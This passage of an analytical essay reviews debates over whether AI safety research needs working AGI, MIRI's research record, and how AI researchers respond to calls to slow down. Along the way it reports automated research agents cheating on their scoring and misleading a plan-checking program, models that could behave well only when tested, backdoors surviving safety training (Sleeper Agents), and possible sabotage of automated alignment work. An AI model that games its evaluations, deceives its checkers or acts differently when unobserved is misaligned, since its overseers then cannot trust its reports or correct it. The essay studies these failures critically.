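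Wang therefore argued that designers could not make an AGI safe just by choosing its first goals carefully. Even the right goals would not be enough, he added, because a system that lacks knowledge can do damage out of ignorance when it meets something new. He also doubted that people could agree on which goals to give it. Designers could perhaps guarantee safety by fixing the system's goals, knowledge and resources, but it would then be an ordinary computer and not intelligent.

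Wang proposed education instead. Parents cannot make sure they only have babies who will never commit a crime, but they can bring their children up well. The developers of an AGI could likewise control its experience, especially in its early years. To know which experiences produce which goals, they would have to understand how the system works, and he expected people to learn most of this from "baby AGIs", as many parents learn by having children. He concluded that people who don't know how to build an AGI have no chance of knowing how to make it safe.

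Wang's argument is stronger against a guarantee of safety than for education. If experience keeps changing an AGI's goals, it can undo a good upbringing after the AGI leaves its teachers. One reader thought the comparison with children was a good reason not to build an AGI. Upbringing also relies on the capacity for affection and the wish for approval that most children are born with. An AGI would have neither unless its developers put them there, so educating one still requires some of the design work that Wang thought could not make it safe.

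### Muehlhauser's replies

Muehlhauser accepted that an AGI would change its instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. But he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. He argued, following Nick Bostrom, that an agent is less likely to achieve its current goals if it lets them change, which is similar to Yudkowsky's point about the murder pill. Stable final goals would make the system predictable in one respect. If a superintelligence's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would succeed, even without knowing how.

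This doesn't fully answer Wang's point, because Wang denied that an AGI's initial goals would always stay in charge. He complained that Muehlhauser's conclusions were mostly about systems like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, and had little to do with NARS, Wang's own adaptive system. Muehlhauser answered that his definition of AGI covered both, since both could use resources efficiently to achieve goals. But two systems can fit that definition and still treat their goals differently. Bostrom's argument also shows only that an agent has a motive to protect its current goals, not that it is able to. Small children have the same motive, but adults change what they want all the time, because children rarely see what is happening and couldn't stop it if they did.

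The reply is a stronger objection to Wang's plan to educate an AGI. At some point the AGI might understand what its teachers are doing and be able to resist them. If it had bad goals by then, further lessons would fail. The teachers would need to finish before that point, and Wang did not explain how they would recognise it.

Muehlhauser also disagreed that safety researchers need early AGIs to work with. He had given Wang a list of open problems and said that most of them do not require knowing how to build an AGI. For example, nobody can tell an AGI to do what humans want without knowing what humans want, and philosophers and AI researchers can study that now. He was right that this question can be studied before AGI exists, so early safety research isn't useless. But knowing what people want does not tell anyone how to make a machine pursue it, and Wang could still be right that researchers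 need early AGIs to work that out. The example is also weaker now, because capabilities research produced language models that can describe human preferences in great detail before philosophers had settled what humans want.

Muehlhauser did not claim that success was likely. He granted that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that it looked impossible at the time, but he thought problems often look impossible until someone has the key insight.

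The two also argued about slowing down. Wang had written that people can achieve higher safety only through more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether he believed this of every subject, and whether scientists should work hard to make the H5N1 bird flu virus, which the virologist Ron Fouchier had already altered, even deadlier to humans. Hardly anyone would say yes, so Wang's principle is false as he stated it. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because virologists knew how flu kills people and had real outbreaks to study, whereas AGI researchers in 2012 could not agree on what an AGI would be. Muehlhauser said he did not intend a broad comparison.

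Wang did not defend the principle, but replied that nobody at the time had the evidence or arguments to justify asking others to slow their research for safety, though anyone was free to promote their own. That is more reasonable, but it is a judgement about the evidence in 2012, so someone who accepted it then could later reject it.

### Friendliness as a kind of design

Four years earlier, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg had made a similar objection to working without a concrete AGI design. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness problems are AGI problems. "Do the right thing", he wrote, "is not a module, it is the AI". He described a friendliness researcher as someone who is looking for an AGI design like anyone else, but has crossed out large parts of the design space as unstable.

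If so, friendliness researchers always have at least a class of designs in mind, which somewhat weakens Legg's objection. But it also means that safety research can't be completed before work on AGI begins, because finishing a theory of friendliness would require working out much of the AGI.

It also makes the results hard for another team to use. One reader later suggested that if Yudkowsky finished his work on friendliness just as somebody else finished an AGI, people might be able to combine the two. Unless friendliness is a module, that would work only if the other team happened to have built the right kind of AGI.

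Legg replied that his point still stood. Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many, was trying to solve a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. He thought it was therefore unlikely to finish first, and that if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky thought researchers had to ignore rivals and time pressure to see what the problem required. That may be the right frame of mind for solving a hard problem, but Legg was asking how long it would take.

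### What MIRI's theory achieved

The institute, by then called MIRI, spent much of the next decade trying to develop safety theory ahead of AGI. Its main programme from 2013 was agent foundations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* explains that because people knew little about how smarter-than-human systems would work, MIRI would develop the basic concepts and theory most likely to help engineers later. This is a sensible response to Wang's objection, because some questions would probably come up with almost any AGI.

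Soares and Fallenstein, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divided the programme into several problems:

- **Realistic world-models:** how a program can reason about a world that contains the program itself.
- **Decision theory:** what makes one action better than another, for instance when others can predict the agent by reading its code.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how confident to be in a mathematical statement without having time to work it out.
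- **Vingean reflection:** how an AI can trust a smarter successor when it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do.
- **Error tolerance:** how to build an AI that lets people correct its mistakes.
- **Value specification:** how to get an AI to learn what people want.

None of these requires a working AGI. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) reported substantial progress, including a major breakthrough on logical uncertainty. It also announced that MIRI would spend about half its time on a second agenda, which focused on machine-learning systems, the kind AI companies were building.

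In 2017 MIRI changed direction again and began a largely secret research project. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, hoped to find practical new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. Gradient descent, the method used to train today's language models, adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether it failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

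That verdict applied to the 2017 project, not to agent foundations, which MIRI continued. MIRI named two theories, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of 2020. Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering.

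Assessing its research as a whole in January 2024, MIRI wrote that people, "including at MIRI", had made little progress on aligning smarter-than-human systems compared with what they would need, and that it would now give priority to policy and communications. Later that year it closed the agent foundations team. Abram Demski (2024), a member of that team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

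This is only weak evidence for Wang's claim that nobody can solve safety without an AGI, because a small group worked on some very hard problems for about ten years, and mathematicians have taken far longer to solve some problems. It is better evidence for Legg's claim that friendliness would take longer than AGI, a worry that MIRI's leaders came to share. Soares said in 2020 that the field was working to a deadline and that his project was moving too slowly to meet it. By 2024, he and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. Before anyone built AGI, they wanted people to enhance human intelligence, which is also an unsolved problem, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted.

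Early theory did help experimenters know what to look for, which gives Muehlhauser some support. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was clarifying the terms used to discuss inner alignment. He later led Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which behaviour that the researchers had planted in a model survived safety training. Theorists had described this kind of failure years before anyone could produce it, but the experimenters needed a real model to find out whether the planted behaviour would survive.

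### What researchers learn from working models

AI companies now use something close to Wang's education: they train a language model, see how it behaves and train it again.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could do part of this work. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to improve much smaller models that anyone can download. The model used for deception was Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

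For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the new model, and the agents shared their results on a forum. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the researchers threw out methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

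The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90%, it has closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five different tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. This stopped the agents from doing well on some tests while ignoring others.

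According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out a model's bad behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Yudkowsky's tank story also shows that a system that learns from a single kind of evidence may learn the wrong thing.

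The agents also beat human researchers, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the methods of six human researchers averaged 20%. But the humans got one attempt each and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with agents supplying many promising methods and people refining them, at a cost of about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person.

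The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method and hoped for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The program that checked for cheating also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases. The check relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models might not do.

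Much of this fits Wang's view. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. Nobody could have tested that in 2012, because no model could produce such answers. The agents also found out what worked by trying it, and starting them with a human researcher's idea made no difference to how well they did.

But the study covered failures that people had already noticed and knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues made this clearer when they dropped "reliably" from the original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and added "well-characterized". They did not check whether the improvements would survive a long period of further training on other tasks, or whether the methods had damaged abilities that nobody measured. The results support Wang's account of how people learn to train AI systems,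 but they provide little evidence about whether people can learn enough before a system becomes dangerous.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable of the day. It believes that some dangers appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only with them. It gives this as a reason for building such models itself.

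Chen and colleagues give some support to the point about dangers. They note that certain failures have no tests, either because they are new in frontier models or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother testing for them. Without a test, the automated researchers have no score to improve.

The point about methods has become stronger since AI began to do research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether frontier models, which already help to develop their successors, can help alignment researchers as much. In the underlying experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

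Chen and colleagues also tried their method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. A weaker model might find it much harder to align one that is far ahead of it.

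These results show that safety researchers benefit from access to frontier models. Somebody has to build a frontier model before anyone can study it, but it doesn't have to be the safety researchers. Researchers outside Anthropic could repeat most of the main study, because the small models are public and Anthropic has released the code, though they would need to rent a capable model to act as the researcher. Only the work on the unreleased version of Opus 4.8 required working at the company.

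Even if safety research needs advanced models, it doesn't necessarily need more advanced ones every year. In 2012, Wang could argue that stopping AI development would leave researchers with nothing to study. Someone who wants to stop in 2026 can reply that researchers now have enough early systems to study for years. Anthropic's argument defeats this reply only if the most important dangers always lie in the next model, and in that case safety research could never be done before the dangerous model is built.

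The usual reply to Anthropic is that lessons from today's models may not hold for stronger ones. The methods worked on models 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging, but stronger models may differ in more important ways than size. When a small model deceives people in a test, it is usually clumsy enough for researchers to notice. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Training could then improve its score by making it safer or by making it better at spotting tests.

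In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This keeps training from making the problem worse, but it doesn't remove any awareness the model already had. Another weakness of the Opus 4.8 result is that Sonnet 5 was working towards a better Petri score from the start, so its 65% partly measures how well it learned to score well on Petri. In the main study, the agents had been working towards other tests, so Petri was an independent check.

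Automated research could also go wrong without any deception. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The AI might sabotage the work, or the research might visibly fail, but their main concern is that it could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice. People would then trust a system they had failed to align. They think this outcome is likely where the work calls for judgement that is hard to check, as much alignment research does. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing failures that a fixed test can score, so their success is no evidence that automated researchers can be trusted with work that no such test can score.

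Harder failures would also take longer to study. Some may show up only when an AI works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Training 150 versions of a small model for 30 minutes each takes 75 hours, or 15 hours if five agents share the work. If each trial took two days, the same search would take 300 days, or 60 with five agents.

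## How AI researchers reacted to being told to wait

Safety research, whether it involves proving theorems or testing real models, needs people who understand AI systems, and most of those people build AI systems for a living. Advocates of putting safety first are therefore asking for help from the same researchers they want to slow down. Critics have long warned that these researchers may neither help nor slow down.

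### How a request to wait can backfire

A hypothetical researcher has spent ten years improving learning algorithms. Someone who has never built an AI system tells her that her work might kill everyone, which she hears partly as an accusation. He asks her to slow down, but she would lose publications and perhaps her job, while he would lose nothing. He explains the danger in terms she doesn't know and links to essays that nobody in her field has reviewed. She decides that he doesn't understand the subject and stops reading. A month later, she ignores a useful paper on how to stop AI systems from cheating on their tests because it comes from the same people.

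Researchers can refuse to slow down and still use safety research, just as many people would oppose a ban on cars and still wear a seat belt. Telling researchers to wait is self-defeating only if their dislike of the demand spreads to safety research.

She might be reacting to any of four things:

- The demand: she doesn't want to stop, however politely somebody asks.
- The tone: she finds the message insulting or can't follow its jargon.
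- The speaker's standing: she doesn't think this person is qualified to judge her work.
- The facts: she understands the argument and thinks it is wrong.

A better tone, or hearing the message from a respected colleague, won't help much if an AI researcher objects to stopping. If she disagrees about the facts, calling her "alienated" avoids her reasons, and she might be right.

Researchers who are rudely told to wait don't always turn against safety research. In 2010, hostile commenters told Ben Goertzel to wait before building AI, but he continued to support safety research and debated it with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute two years later.

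### The exchange with Pei Wang

Muehlhauser was much more polite when he wrote to Pei Wang in April 2012. He first listed points they agreed on, then asked what Wang thought of speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research. Wang called the suggestion wrong, arguing in part that to "ban a scientific research according to imaginary risks" does as much harm as risky research.

Nobody had proposed a ban, but Muehlhauser never corrected the word. In his reply, he accepted Wang's remark about bans with "Yes, of course" and argued that the risks were not imaginary. Two days later, Wang dropped the word himself and wrote only of asking others to "decelerate", but he still rejected the idea. The misunderstanding therefore didn't cause the disagreement, though it probably made the proposal sound more hostile than it was.

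Readers discussed the dialogue on LessWrong, a web forum where many people shared the institute's concerns. One defended the proposal as a shift of emphasis, not a decrease in research. Another replied that it meant slowing down the work Wang cared about and speeding up the work the institute cared about, as though the institute wanted a larger share of the resources. This suspicion was reasonable, since the institute depended on donations for safety research and was recommending more of it.

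The complaints about tone focused on one paragraph, in which Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible, then quoted Yudkowsky's slogan "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" and linked to several LessWrong posts. One reader called the paragraph "alienating and potentially condescending". Some of the links explained ordinary phrases such as "wrong question", and another reader thought this implied that a professor of AI needed a blog to teach him the idea. A long-standing member of the forum found the same paragraph wonderfully clear, which may explain why nobody caught the problem before publication.

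The dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang contains no complaint from Wang himself about the tone. But he couldn't get hold of one paper that Muehlhauser relied on, and he didn't have time to review another in detail. Muehlhauser wrote afterwards that he wished Wang had read the articles, since they were meant to explain why positions like Wang's were mistaken. A reader suggested naming two essential papers at the start, because a busy person sent five links will probably open none.

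Professional standing also affected the debate. One reader described the dialogue as a "Young Upstart Outsider" calling an "Established Academic Researcher" a mad scientist. Wang had written that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach, and that they had ignored it because nobody had bothered to criticise it. A reader with no background in AI said he would have dismissed the theorist as a crank if a physicist had written this about a theory of physics.

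But most of Wang's objections were about facts, such as whether anyone could make an AGI safe without early ones to study. Muehlhauser could have removed every link and slogan without answering those objections. When one of the institute's sympathisers concluded that it needed to communicate better, somebody replied that they should first consider the simpler possibility that the institute had a bad argument.

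Another proposal was to give up on people like Wang and approach students, who would lose less by deciding that AI research is dangerous. In support, someone quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The advice may have been sound, but the remark was unfair as an explanation of Wang's position, because he had just given several technical reasons for it and the institute's own staff drew salaries that depended on AI being dangerous.

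### What researchers say they want

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has repeatedly asked authors at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round. The group asked again in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a round from autumn 2023.

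| Year of survey | Researchers who replied | Response rate | Want more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by about twenty points and then held steady, which suggests that years of warnings did not turn the field against it. The true increase may be larger, because researchers were comparing with the amount of safety research being done at the time, and there was far more of it in 2023 than in 2016.

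Support for slower AI progress is much weaker than support for more safety research. In the 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years than it does now. Another 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose a faster one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% of them wanted more safety research but did not want AI to slow down (70 − 35), and at least 8% wanted both more safety research and faster AI (70 + 38 − 100).

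Safety research is popular in the field but a slowdown is divisive, which is good evidence that campaigners who ask for both face a separate obstacle in the demand for a slowdown. It isn't evidence that this demand drives anyone away from safety research, because the survey did not measure how people feel about the campaigners themselves.

The low response rates leave some doubt about all these figures. In 2023, 85% of those invited did not respond, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. The answers are also about three years old and predate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

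Many researchers think the danger is real. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reported that the median researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. The figures came from her own group's survey, and the number depends on how the question is worded. Still, it is hard to explain the resistance to slowing down by saying that researchers see no risk.

### Whether they know the arguments

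In 2022, many researchers had not properly heard the argument for waiting, so they could hardly have rejected it. That year Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and took them through the main arguments, including the claim that a capable AI would resist being switched off. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that they were divided over whether the arguments were valid. Five or six months after the interviews, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

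This is a large effect for one conversation, though the researchers were judging the effect on themselves, and a lasting effect doesn't have to mean agreement. Gates was asking people what they thought and whether alignment research interested them, which is easier to listen to than a request to stop work.

Field (2025) studied the same problem in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Muehlhauser had used a version of this phrase with Wang in 2012, and a reader cited it as a point where he got lost, as most of the experts in Field's sample apparently would have too.

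The least concerned experts in the survey were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain those concepts better. But people who find the subject unconvincing may also choose not to read about it, in which case teaching them the concepts would change few minds. The survey found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. Wang, who wanted to raise an AGI like a child, would not fit neatly into either camp.

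### Which messages researchers prefer

Gates also ran a pilot study with Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), which compared ways of presenting the risk. They gave 28 machine-learning researchers a set of introductory texts and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred technical texts, mostly written by and for machine-learning researchers, to more philosophical ones.

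This result fits the complaints about both jargon and outsiders, but it can't distinguish between them because the texts differed in author, style and content. The sample was also small, at 28 people, and the study didn't test a demand to stop. To test that, an experiment would have to give AI researchers the same argument with and without a request to slow down, and under different authors' names. The experimenters could then offer every participant an unrelated safety paper and count how many opened it, to see whether the dislike spreads to other safety work.

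Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning, gave similar advice based on experience. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he found academics generally open to the subject. He recommended explaining instead of trying to convince, discussing technical problems before mentioning extinction, and pointing people to academic papers. He chose whom to talk to and judged the results himself, so his account is more useful for planning such conversations than for measuring academic opinion. It is still evidence against the idea that academics refuse to discuss safety with anyone who worries about it.

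People inside the safety movement have made many of the same criticisms. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. Eight said it was too insular, and two of those wanted more contact with universities. Six thought it communicated badly. Four said some people in it pushed views that were too extreme or weird. Two objected to its jargon, such as "x-risk" for a risk to human existence and "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe.

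These are minimum counts, because McLean did not raise every topic in every interview. The interviewees already accepted that AI might threaten human existence, so their answers show what insiders think puts others off. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

The group didn't agree on a remedy. David Krueger, one of the experts, thought safety advocates were too afraid of sensational language. He argued that a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and states the concern clearly. Krueger could be right about the public and Hobbhahn about academics, since language that gets the public's attention may put academics off.

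Richard Ngo told McLean that the movement looked like a group seeking power because it raised a lot of money, tried to gain influence in companies and governments, kept some of its research secret and favoured people who shared its worries when giving out jobs and grants. Outsiders cannot easily tell people who want influence to prevent a catastrophe from people who just want influence. Better wording would not solve this problem, and Ngo's answer, which takes longer, was for the movement to be more open and to show that it was competent.

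### Constraints and motives

Seth Baum, who heads the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, turned worries of this kind into a general argument. His paper *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguished two ways of changing what AI researchers do. Extrinsic measures use constraints or incentives to get them to build safer AI even if they do not want to, while intrinsic measures make them want to. Baum thought earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

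Baum's main reason was that researchers' motives can decide whether a constraint works. Suppose a law requires companies to test new models for safety before release. Engineers who think the test is worthwhile will look for dangers it misses, but those who resent it will do the minimum, and they know the system far better than any inspector. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2001, when he compared a law requiring friendliness to one requiring modular code.

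The argument shows that constraints work better with willing researchers, not that they are useless without them. Many drivers dislike speed limits but slow down when they see a police car. A limit on the size of a training run would probably depend less on goodwill than a requirement to "make it safe", because an inspector can count computer chips more easily than check a system's goals. Baum recommended studying the social psychology of AI researchers before deciding how to influence them, and surveys since then have only begun to do that.

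Scientists have sometimes accepted tight restrictions that came from within their own field. Grace gives the example of the biologists who organised a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then drew up rules prohibiting certain experiments. She also describes how physicists around Leo Szilard tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Physicists could send a paper to a journal to establish that they had made a discovery first, and ask the journal to delay publication. Those who did so gave up prompt publication but kept credit for the discovery, which mattered most to their careers.

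In both cases, the people asking had undisputed standing and made a specific demand. Neither group asked its whole field to wait until someone solved a problem that might take decades, which the strictest version of the safety-first view would require.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

The clearest attempt to change the message was a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who worried about superintelligence. The meeting produced an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial but did not ask anyone to stop building AI. An attached document listed problems that researchers could start on.

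Thousands of people signed the letter, including leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and the founders of DeepMind. Signing did not require believing in a hard takeoff or accepting that anyone should wait, and LeCun later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human existence. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research, and the institute awarded grants to 37 projects that summer.

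By then the safety-first view had been public for more than a decade without winning nearly this much support from the field. The new framing was only one of several changes that made agreement easier. The organisers had money to offer, while earlier advocates had mostly offered criticism. Respected AI researchers were delivering the message. Neural networks had improved quickly since 2012, so powerful AI seemed less remote, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the subject better known in 2014.

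The letter also won broad support partly by leaving out what people disagreed about. Its signatories included the people trying to build AGI, and nothing in it required them to slow down. People who think safety research only has to grow can still count the letter as a success, but those who think safety must be finished before AGI have less reason to.

### Whether to keep the alliance with AI companies

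By 2022 many safety researchers worked inside the leading AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this arrangement that August in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. The title comes from a joke about a world where oil companies and Greenpeace belong to the same friendly community. Alexander took seriously a question readers often asked him, which was why people who thought AI could end the world were so friendly with those building it.

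Alexander thought AI companies and the people working on alignment were allies, and that the case for breaking the alliance was "pretty slim". The companies funded safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams access to the latest models. They might also cooperate on stopgaps, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. A campaign to shame the companies would do the most harm to those most responsive to shame, and less careful ones could take the lead.

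His other argument was about recruitment. Safety research needs AI researchers, and most of those who weren't already in the field were students, academics or open-source contributors, whom he described as neutral or positive about safety. If the safety movement did all it could to prevent AI research, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as "a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life". The movement might still recruit a few of them, but with much more difficulty.

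In her essay that December, Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who made a similar prediction about regulation. He expected that trying to slow AGI research by law would fail, because people like scientific progress, and that it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Grace disagreed, arguing that pushing for caution is cooperative. Most AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that AI could do so, so somebody who pushes for caution is helping them get what they want. She also asked why safety researchers had to keep quiet about what they wanted in order to cooperate, while companies could go ahead with the dangerous work and still count as cooperating.

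She objected in particular to the word "defecting", which game theorists use for betraying a partner. She wrote that safety advocates who fear retaliation from companies should say they might be punished, since "defecting" suggests they would deserve it. The word could also make the problem worse, she argued, as when a man keeps calling an evening with his friends "cheating on my partner" until his partner reasonably begins to mind.

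This is a good point about morality, but Alexander's argument doesn't need the moral language. If companies close their safety teams, the loss is the same whether or not they had a right to. Grace accepts that the people who control AI development might respond badly, but she doesn't estimate how badly, and the practical dispute depends on that.

Her more useful reply is that somebody else could make the demand. Even if a campaign by safety researchers would look like betrayal, most other people with an interest in the outcome have no alliance to break. A union or a church could ask for slower AI while the safety teams stayed on good terms with their employers. This would work only if AI researchers distinguished between the two groups, which angry researchers might not try to do.

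Grace also thought that people imagine the demand as more extreme than it has to be, and that the phrase "slow down AI" makes them think of terrorism, sabotage or an impossible world government. She listed milder measures, including moving money to safer research, agreeing in advance on when to pause a line of work, and organising researchers who already fear their work could be catastrophic. Ten years earlier, Wang had likewise read "decelerate" as "ban".

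The surveys support part of each argument. Alexander was right that researchers were favourable to safety, since 69% of those surveyed in 2022 wanted it to have higher priority. Grace claimed that pushing for caution is cooperative with "many if not most" AI researchers. "Many" is correct, but "most" is doubtful if caution means going slower, which only about 35% preferred in 2023.

That year also provided a rough test of Alexander's prediction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a widely reported letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Support for safety research hadn't collapsed by that autumn, when 70% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed still wanted it to have more priority. The test is imperfect because ChatGPT had also made the risks more vivid in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss of goodwill.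 A researcher can also support safety research in general while avoiding everyone who signed the letter.

Alexander's essay gives little attention to the alliance's drawbacks. Three of the experts McLean interviewed thought the safety movement was too close to the big AI companies. Safety researchers who work there have a financial interest in their employer's success, and their contracts can limit what they say about it, in some cases for life. Daniel Filan, another of the experts, used the oil comparison as a warning. He said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, something would seem to have gone wrong. He still thought a movement needs some people working inside companies and some putting pressure on them from outside, and he found it hard to tell which does more good.

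### The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for pacing in frontier AI development. Alexander had worried that talk of slowing down would instead unite AI researchers against the people who raised it.

This is strong evidence against the claim that any such call must alienate the people who build AI. It fits better with Grace's view that many of them share the concern and might act on it if somebody organised them. The signatories also had standing that the Singularity Institute lacked in 2012, because nobody could dismiss them as outsiders who had never worked at an AI company.

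The letter can't show which of the four causes made the difference. The signers were insiders, AI had become far more capable, and people had argued about the issue publicly for years since Wang and Muehlhauser wrote to each other. Some employees may have signed because they now believed the danger was real, and others because they had long been worried and now had others to sign with them. Signing a letter about the whole industry is also easier than stopping one's own work, and an employee can want every company to slow down together while thinking it pointless to slow down alone.

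A list of signatures also doesn't show what share of employees agree. If 2,000 people saw the letter and could have signed, 1,100 signatures would be a majority, but out of 20,000 they would be 5.5%. Those who signed may have been unusually worried or unusually secure in their jobs. Others may have agreed but kept quiet for fear of their managers, so the list could understate support as easily as exaggerate it. Some employees of AI companies also aren't researchers, so a count of employees is not a count of AI researchers.

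Most importantly, the list leaves out anyone the letter annoyed. An engineer who read it, felt accused and stopped listening to the safety team would be missing from the list, as would one who never saw the letter. To detect that reaction, someone would have to survey a random sample of employees before and after such a letter, and ask whether they still read safety research as well as whether they wanted to slow down.

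## Influencing whoever builds advanced AI first

Winning over most AI researchers would still not stop AI if the few who carried on could build it by themselves. In the published version of the chapter he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous plan needs everyone, because one person or small group can ruin it.
- A majority plan needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters, but survives a few refusals.
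- A local plan needs only one group with enough talent, money and determination to do a particular job.

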